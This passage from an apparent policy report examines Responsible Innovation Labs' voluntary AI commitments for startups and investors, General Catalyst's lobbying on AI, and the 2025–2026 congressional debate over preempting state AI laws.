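Charities have paid for much of RIL's work, including its code of conduct for wealthy investors. The Ford Foundation has made four grants totalling $1.5 million, and Ford Foundation's *Responsible Innovation Labs, Inc* shows that the latest, for $500,000, runs from March 2025 to December 2026. MacArthur Foundation's *Responsible Innovation Labs* lists another $400,000. Taneja's family foundation gave $250,000, according to Impala's *Taneja Family Foundation C/O Hemant Taneja Director*. RIL also received a grant of more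 than $1 million in 2024. It probably came from Pivotal Philanthropies, because the only other funders that Impala's *Responsible Innovation Labs Inc* names for that year are Ford and Taneja's foundation. RIL said in its 2023 tax filing, reproduced by Siviq, that it needed a better business model before it asked the industry for regular payments.

Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) began work on AI standards in 2023. Its *Overview* names the 20 people in the core working group. They included Taneja, two of his staff, and the heads of three companies General Catalyst had backed: Hippocratic AI, Hive and Grammarly. Anthropic, in which the firm later invested, sent a policy analyst. The group also included former officials, a dean from MIT, and ethics specialists from Meta and Salesforce, but nobody from a union or a consumer group. The Commerce Department commented on RIL's work.

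### The five commitments

RIL published its Voluntary Responsible AI Commitments for Startups and Investors on 14 November 2023, at an event in San Francisco with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. A 15-page protocol explained how to carry them out. Investors who signed promised to consider the protocol in due diligence and to encourage their portfolio companies to adopt it, according to Sherry's *5 Steps Your Business Needs to Take to Build Responsible AI*. They did not promise to make companies follow it, and often they couldn't have. Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023) pointed out that a venture firm rarely controls a company by itself.

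The first commitment is to secure organisational buy-in, for which Sherry describes a regular meeting of people from every part of the business. This could be useful even in a twelve-person startup whose software ranks rental applicants for landlords. The engineers may think of the ranking as advice until a salesperson mentions that busy landlords reject everyone in the bottom half. An investor can ask who runs the meeting and whether that person has ever delayed a launch.

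The startup must also forecast risks and benefits. It considers how reliable and secure its model is, where the data came from and whether the results might be biased. Here the data are landlords' past decisions, so the software may learn their prejudices. It may also give low scores to recent immigrants, who have had little time to build a credit history. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler told clients in *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development in Absence of Regulatory Guidance* that it expected investors who had signed the commitments to look for a clear forecast of this kind.

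Auditing and testing come next. The startup runs its software on the records of 1,000 former tenants who all paid their rent on time, so the software is wrong whenever it marks one of them as risky.

| Former tenants, all of whom paid on time | Number | Wrongly marked as risky | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 600 | 36 | 6% |
| Short credit history | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 116 | 11.6% |

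The overall rate hides the fact that reliable tenants with short credit histories are more than three times as likely to get a bad mark. The protocol suggests remedies that would help here, such as having a person review low scores, limiting what landlords may use the software for and continuing to watch for errors. Lowenstein Sandler also expected investors to look for red-teaming, in which testers attack a product to find its weaknesses. But Sherry's account gives no error rate at which a company should hold a product back, so the startup could run this test, write down the result and launch anyway.

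The transparency commitment might make that more embarrassing. Under it, Sherry reports, companies should consider publishing a statement of how they use AI and its risks, along with a model card for each new version. A model card is a short document that describes what the model is for and how the company tested it. A card that gave only the 11.6% figure would be accurate but misleading, so an investor should ask for the results for each group. Even a good card would mostly inform landlords, and the applicants they turn down may never learn that software ranked them.

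Finally, the startup commits to regular improvement. It should repeat the forecast and the tests as the product changes, and tell the people concerned what it has found. For example, if it starts selling to landlords in a city with many more recent immigrants, the overall error rate it measured earlier will be too low. By then its investors have finished their due diligence and own the shares. They can still raise the problem at a board meeting, if they have a seat, or before they invest more, but a public scandal would now hurt them too.

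### Who checks?

Confino (2023), in *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage "responsible" AI use*, reported before the launch that signatories would agree to regular audits of their AI. Sherry describes audits that companies carry out on themselves, although Confino's wording suggests an outside inspector. According to InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups*, the commitments aren't binding, and investors and startups have to enforce them themselves. Neither Sherry nor Lowenstein Sandler mentions a reporting duty, an outside auditor or a penalty.

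RIL would have struggled to check whether signatories kept the commitments. It spent $1.14 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Responsible Innovation Labs Inc*. Even if it had spent all of that on inspections, it would have had only about $11,000 for each of 100 signatories, and General Catalyst alone has hundreds of portfolio companies. Taneja was also a director of RIL, so any inspector would have had to report on a director's own firm.

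An easier way for an investor to make such promises enforceable is to put them in the contract when it invests. Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security*, another voluntary pledge, covers new investments that the signatory leads and says that the commitments may go into the deal documents or be part of the board's oversight. This is still optional, but it comes when an investor has the most power over a company. General Catalyst had an early chance to seek similar terms when it joined Mistral's Series A a few weeks after the launch, although a16z was the lead investor.

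The protocol also weakens Taneja's argument against regulators. If a startup writes forecasts, keeps test results and publishes model cards, regulators can read them as easily as investors can, so they have much more to inspect than a room full of servers.

### Supporters and critics

Reports differ on how many organisations signed because they count different things. The 35 signatories reported at the launch were investors, and Taneja said more than 15 other companies had also signed. By February 2024, Lowenstein Sandler counted over 100 venture funds "and others in the technology industry". RIL's tax filing reports more than 100 organisations, including more than 50 venture firms.

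Some founders disliked the idea. *Responsible Innovation Lab*, a Ben's Bites newsletter item, reported that Taneja and the firms on the list were "getting roasted" online, where people treated it as a list of investors to avoid. The founders' worry is understandable. A twelve-person startup that spends a month on forecasts and model cards loses a month of product work, and every customer and regulator may come to expect a commitment that is voluntary today. Large companies already have staff for this and would barely notice the extra work.

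RIL answered that it had written the protocol for startups because they don't have such staff. Its executive director, Gaurab Bansal, said in Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023) that trust would help AI companies grow and that building in responsibility early is more efficient. His argument is plausible for a startup that sells to banks or hospitals, which ask hard questions before they buy, but less so for one that sells to landlords, who may not care how the software treats the applicants they reject.

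Taneja's reply was more political. He said President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two weeks earlier and denounced by much of Silicon Valley, mostly required companies to report information but might lead to rules that slowed innovation. He said investors would do better to work with Washington than to fight it. Axios had already reported that one purpose of the commitments was to head off regulation, which gave founders who feared regulation some reason to welcome them and gave people who wanted binding rules a reason to be suspicious.

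The opposite criticism is that unenforced promises won't change much. Bansal told Axios that the aim was to create "a mindset of responsibility", and he expected founders and investors to hold each other to their word. But a founder who needs money is unlikely to report an investor for asking too few questions, and an investor who exposes a startup's failings lowers the value of its own stake. Without penalties, the prisoner's dilemma that worries Taneja remains, since a startup that skips its tests still gets to market first.

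The best evidence on how companies keep such promises comes from the commitments that the White House obtained from leading AI developers, starting with seven of them in July 2023. Researchers later scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about meeting those commitments. On average the companies earned only about half of the available points, and they scored especially badly on protecting their models' weights from theft. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because it may have done the work without disclosing it, as companies often do with security. But journalists and officials were watching these famous companies closely, whereas RIL's signatories include many small private firms that publish much less, and its investors promised only to encourage and consider. RIL's signatories would probably score lower on a similar test, but it would be harder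 to tell whether they had done anything wrong.

No signatory appears to have published a report on its own compliance. Radical Ventures, an investor that signed, has published its framework for checking AI companies and asked other investors to share cases with the confidential details removed. A few such cases would show what an investor asked, what it learned and whether it ever refused to fund a startup because of a bad answer. RIL admitted in its 2023 filing that it needed better measures of its impact than the number of signatories or event attendees.

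It is unclear how much Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) still does with the commitments. The Startups and Society Initiative, a founders' group with similar aims, has merged into it. The resources listed in RIL's newsletter for 2024 and 2025 include a guide to elections and an essay on technology and human flourishing, but no review of what signatories have done. Lack of money was probably not the reason, since RIL ended 2024 with $1.56 million in net assets, more than it had spent that year.

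## What has General Catalyst asked Congress to do about AI?

Three weeks after Responsible Innovation Labs published its commitments, General Catalyst cited them to support its own requests to Congress. Teresa Carlson, a former Amazon and Microsoft executive who advised the firm, did so in her written statement to the Senate's AI forum on 6 December 2023.

Carlson wrote that the most important thing the government could do was encourage America's allies to adopt uniform AI rules that favour innovation. She wanted data to move securely between allied countries, because Chinese developers start with the data of more than a billion people. Some allies would insist on keeping defence data at home, and she asked that American companies be free to serve them there. She also asked the government to lower the cost of computing through research funding, credits and investment, because she considered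 it the biggest constraint on AI companies and thought it favoured incumbents.

None of these requests would have required an AI developer to do anything. Cheaper computing would help small startups and university laboratories, but also General Catalyst's own AI companies.

### The General Catalyst Institute

Carlson and Maryam Mujica, a former State Department official, joined the firm full-time in July 2024, according to General Catalyst's *Fostering Policies for a More Globally Resilient World* (2024). They ran the General Catalyst Institute, which the firm launched that year to work with governments on AI, health care, defence, manufacturing and energy. Carlson, its first president, said in Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024) that "light touch regulation is good, over-regulation stomps out innovation". She had learned at Amazon, during the alarm over facial recognition,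 that involving officials early can save a company time.

The Institute promotes policies and also helps portfolio companies deal with governments, including as customers. Sourcery's *How to Sell to the CIA*, which introduces an interview with Carlson, describes the Institute's mission as giving more than 1,000 portfolio companies an "unfair advantage" with policymakers. In 2023 Carlson told senators that the firm wanted to be a voice for founders in general, even those who had not yet started their companies. Representing founders in general conflicts with helping portfolio companies whenever a rule would favor General Catalyst's startups over other investors' startups.

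At the launch, General Catalyst also announced a committee to advise on responsible innovation and risk in defence. Its founding members were a former chief operating officer of the CIA and a retired general who had been legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Institute's web page did not mention the committee in November 2026, by which time Mujica had become president.

The Institute's main reports cover European procurement, American defence and American health care. On AI, General Catalyst lists a letter to the White House with recommendations for its AI Action Plan, a response to a White House request about regulatory reform, an analysis of the technical standards under the EU AI Act, and a report with the Middle East Institute on AI in the Gulf states.

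General Catalyst also lobbies directly. The American Bazaar reported that the firm had spent $500,000 on federal lobbying in 2025 by August, compared with $1.49 million for a16z and $120,000 for Sequoia Capital. An April 2026 filing in the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026) names four in-house lobbyists, all of whom had previously worked in Congress or the executive branch. The entry for AI reads "General issues relating to AI" and names no bill, so the filing shows that the firm lobbied Congress on AI but not what it wanted.

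### The moratorium and the May 2025 hearing

General Catalyst made its fullest public statement to Congress on 21 May 2025, when Marc Bhargava testified to a House subcommittee on commerce. Bhargava is an investor who co-leads the firm's Creation strategy.

A week earlier, the full committee had approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large tax and spending bill. The moratorium, a form of preemption (federal law displacing state law), would have stopped states and cities from enforcing laws aimed at AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. States could still have enforced laws that apply regardless of technology, such as fraud laws, and laws that made AI easier to deploy. Congress had no federal AI law ready to replace the rules the moratorium would have suspended.

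Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had chaired the House AI Task Force, defended the moratorium. The same bill offered $500 million to bring AI into federal agencies, and he thought conflicting state laws would obstruct this. He told the hearing he would love the moratorium to last months rather than years, and that its length was meant to get everyone to negotiate. He also feared that states would defend any AI laws they had already written, as they had with privacy.

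In his written testimony, Bhargava called regulatory certainty at the federal level "the single-most important variable". He warned that premature rules could push innovation offshore, but also that a complete absence of guardrails could do real harm. He made four recommendations:

1. Investors should demand transparency, less bias and ethical standards before a startup has found a product that customers want.
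2. Companies should adopt model cards, audits and red-teaming early, as an industry best practice.
3. Government, industry, academics and civil society should write and test standards together.
4. Government should support sandboxes, pilot programmes and public research.

The first two are mostly advice to the private sector, and the first would give investors like General Catalyst a larger role.

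At the hearing, Obernolte described Bhargava as supporting the moratorium "with some caveats". Bhargava did not mention the moratorium in his written testimony or, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce transcript, at the hearing. He asked for a bipartisan federal framework "rather than leaving it to the States". That request is consistent with a moratorium, but also with the view of Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, that Congress should pass national protections first and deal with preemption afterwards. It is unclear whether Bhargava supports the moratorium, though he did not correct Obernolte's description.

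### Four checks and a required model card

Bhargava told the subcommittee that General Catalyst makes four checks on every AI company before it invests. It looks at how the company collects and filters its training data, examines the systems that train the model, and stress-tests the outputs. It also asks the founder to write down what harm the technology might do. These overlap only partly with the 2023 commitments:

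| General Catalyst's check | Closest 2023 commitment | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Forecasting risks and benefits | Only what the company publishes |
| Training systems | None | Usually nothing |
| Outputs | Auditing and testing | How a public product behaves, but not the firm's own test results |
| Founder's account of possible harms | Forecasting risks and benefits | Nothing, unless the founder publishes it |
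| None | Organisational buy-in | Usually nothing |
| None | Transparency | Whether the company publishes model cards |
| None | Regular improvement | Changes between one model card and the next |

The checks take place before the firm invests, but transparency and regular improvement matter most afterwards, when the product has users. Many startups would also struggle with the first two checks because they build on another company's model. A company that adapts Claude for accountants can describe its own data but not all the data Anthropic used to train Claude.

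Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the large technology companies, told the hearing that the law should require big developers to disclose what data they use. One reason she gave was that the small firms that build on their models can't otherwise find out why something went wrong. Such a rule would make General Catalyst's due diligence easier.

Bhargava partly agreed with her position. Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, asked whether disclosures such as model cards should be voluntary, required only for high-risk uses or required across the industry. He answered that they could be required "as long as it is minimalistic". This goes further than the 2023 commitments and than his written testimony for the same hearing, which called model cards a best practice. He added that the rules must be simple and the agency must have people who can evaluate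 what companies send it.

He did not define "minimalistic", and the definition matters a great deal. On a very short form, the tenant-ranking startup might report only its overall error rate, while on a slightly longer one it would report the rate for each group. The longer form would take almost no extra work, because the startup already has the figures.

The four subjects he suggested for federal rules were the same as his firm's four checks. He said his firm of about 200 people applied those checks to all its AI investments, which is some evidence that startups can manage them. The overlap also means companies General Catalyst had already checked would have less new work than their rivals.

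### Do state laws hurt startups more?

Bhargava's main argument for a single law was that large companies have "buildings full of lawyers" and startups don't. This is partly right, because much of the cost of understanding a law is the same for companies of any size. Suppose the tenant-ranking startup has revenue of $2 million and operates in ten states, and each state's AI law costs it $40,000 a year. It would spend $400,000 a year on compliance, or 20% of its revenue. A rival with revenue of $2 billion would pay the same amount, which is 0.02% of its revenue. With one federal law at $40,000, the startup would spend 2% of its revenue and the rival 0.002%.

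The startup is much better off under the federal law, but as a share of revenue its burden is still a thousand times its rival's. To reduce that disadvantage, lawmakers have to exempt small companies or require less of them, and a state can do this as easily as Congress.

The evidence on costs was weak. Bhargava cited his experience running a digital-asset company, which had struggled to compete with a larger company across different states. Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, who supported the moratorium, said there was no good data yet on what Colorado's AI law would cost because it was not in force. Several speakers cited the more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in the states that year, but most bills never become law. Kak said that about half of the proposed state legislation concerned deepfakes, which would have little effect on a startup that sells accounting software.

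In its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), General Catalyst later advised health companies to compare states' regulatory environments when choosing where to launch, which is somewhat at odds with the complaint. A company that sells to hospitals can do this, and may even benefit from differences between states, but a company whose consumer app reaches every state on its first day doesn't have that choice.

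Kak objected that a moratorium would remove protections without replacing them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who supported the moratorium, answered that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws already cover harm done with AI. Both are partly right. If the tenant-ranking software illegally discriminated against an applicant, she could still sue under a moratorium. But she would first need to know that software had ranked her, and the moratorium would stop the state from enforcing a law that required landlords to tell her, because such a law would be aimed at AI. Kak said Colorado's law required disclosures and impact assessments for decisions this important.

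Her most striking examples help her case less. AI systems had cut home care for 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas and wrongly accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud. Both happened without a moratorium, so leaving states free to regulate doesn't guarantee that they will protect people. But it does let them respond afterwards, which the moratorium would have made much harder.

Bhargava's historical example also supports both sides. He said that states had passed a patchwork of internet laws on privacy and fraud until Congress set a national framework in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. That law helped internet companies, particularly by protecting websites from liability for what their users post. But Congress has never passed a comprehensive privacy law, as several members complained at the hearing, and the American internet industry grew enormously anyway. The better argument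 for his position is that one good federal law would be cheaper to follow than many state laws, but that doesn't justify suspending the state laws for ten years while Congress tries to write one.

### The complaints about Europe

Brett Guthrie, the committee's Republican chairman, asked Bhargava what was excessive in European regulation. Bhargava cited a requirement, which he thought was in Article 10 of the EU AI Act, that datasets be relevant, representative, "free of errors" and complete. He said that in more than a decade in technology he had probably never seen a dataset without errors.

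He was describing the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The Act as passed in 2024 instead requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. The article also applies only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. European lawmakers had therefore dealt with his objection a year before he raised it. A startup could still complain that "the best extent possible" is vague, since it can't easily tell how much data cleaning would satisfy a regulator, but this is a much smaller problem than having to make the data perfect.

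In his other example, he said European AI companies in the portfolio had sent auditors material on three models, waited more than a year and never really heard back. He didn't name the companies or the auditors. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, nine months before the hearing, so a wait of more than a year must have begun earlier. The Act therefore didn't cause the delay, though the delay may have been real and expensive.

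Europe is an odd example to use as a warning against a patchwork of laws. Heather pointed out that the EU would never let its member states regulate AI separately, so the Act gives companies the single framework Bhargava wanted from Congress, though he disliked the Act's contents. If a uniform law is too strict or too weak, no neighbouring state has a better one.

### A sandbox for Hippocratic AI

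In a regulatory sandbox, an agency lets a company try a product under supervision, often with some of the usual rules relaxed, and uses the results to decide what permanent rules to write. Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, asked Bhargava for successful examples. He named Hippocratic AI and disclosed that it was in the firm's portfolio and had come to the hearing.

This did not really answer her question, because he was proposing a sandbox for medical AI, not describing one that had worked. He said the government, the companies and their investors could watch the results together and use them to develop rules for health care. The idea is sensible if the agency sees all the calls, including the bad ones, and can end the trial. Investors should have less say, because they lose money if the trial fails.

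By August 2025 the firm was using the word "sandbox" more loosely. In its article on the AI Action Plan, it described HATCo, its hospital subsidiary, as "functioning as a health innovation sandbox". But HATCo is not a regulator, and General Catalyst has invested in the companies whose products HATCo tries out. In the same article, the firm advised health AI companies to present their products as "complementing, not replacing, healthcare workers". Because this was sales advice, such assurances deserve some caution.

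### From the moratorium to the bills of late 2026

The House passed the moratorium the day after the hearing, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill. Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group that had wanted the moratorium, complained in *After Reconciliation* that the text already let states enforce general safety, privacy and child welfare laws.

The White House published its AI Action Plan later that month, and General Catalyst welcomed it as a move from "cautious regulation to strategic acceleration". The firm told founders that the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI "fundamentally changes the game" for companies whose products have both civilian and military uses. Taneja had defended that order to Silicon Valley in 2023.

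President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order seeking a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reported that the order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, and that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, and the Justice Department joined the case. The court blocked enforcement within weeks, and Colorado's lawmakers moved to replace the law with a narrower one, Jung reported.

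The White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation on 20 March 2026. The framework did not itself change the law, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). It recommended sandboxes, industry-led standards and federal preemption of state AI laws that impose undue burdens, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. Bhargava had asked for much the same, but the White House wanted existing agencies to regulate AI, while he had stressed that someone in government must be able to evaluate what companies disclose.

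In June, Obernolte published a draft of the Great American AI Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had told the 2025 hearing that the moratorium was a giveaway to the technology industry. Your AI Reference's *Congress Unveils 269-Page Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft would displace state laws on the development of AI but not on its use, and only for three years. Unlike the moratorium, the draft would replace some state duties with federal ones. ArcaMax reported that developers who failed to comply with the draft's audit requirements could owe up to $1 million a day, and the industry group NetChoice called the auditing regime aggressive.

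Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed for the most advanced models, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it preempted too much state law. The laws it would displace include California's requirement that developers disclose information about their training data, which is the first subject on Bhargava's list for federal rules.

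The proposals before Congress in early December 2026 move further from what Bhargava asked for. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) described three: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Schiff's bill would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which could supply the expertise Bhargava wanted. But none would override stronger state laws, so startups would still face different rules in different states.

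General Catalyst and its Institute do not appear to have taken a public position on any of these three proposals, on the June draft or on the March framework. They also do not appear to have endorsed or opposed the 2025 moratorium by name. The Institute does endorse particular bills. Its website records its support for the SPEED Act, which would make it quicker to get permits for energy projects.
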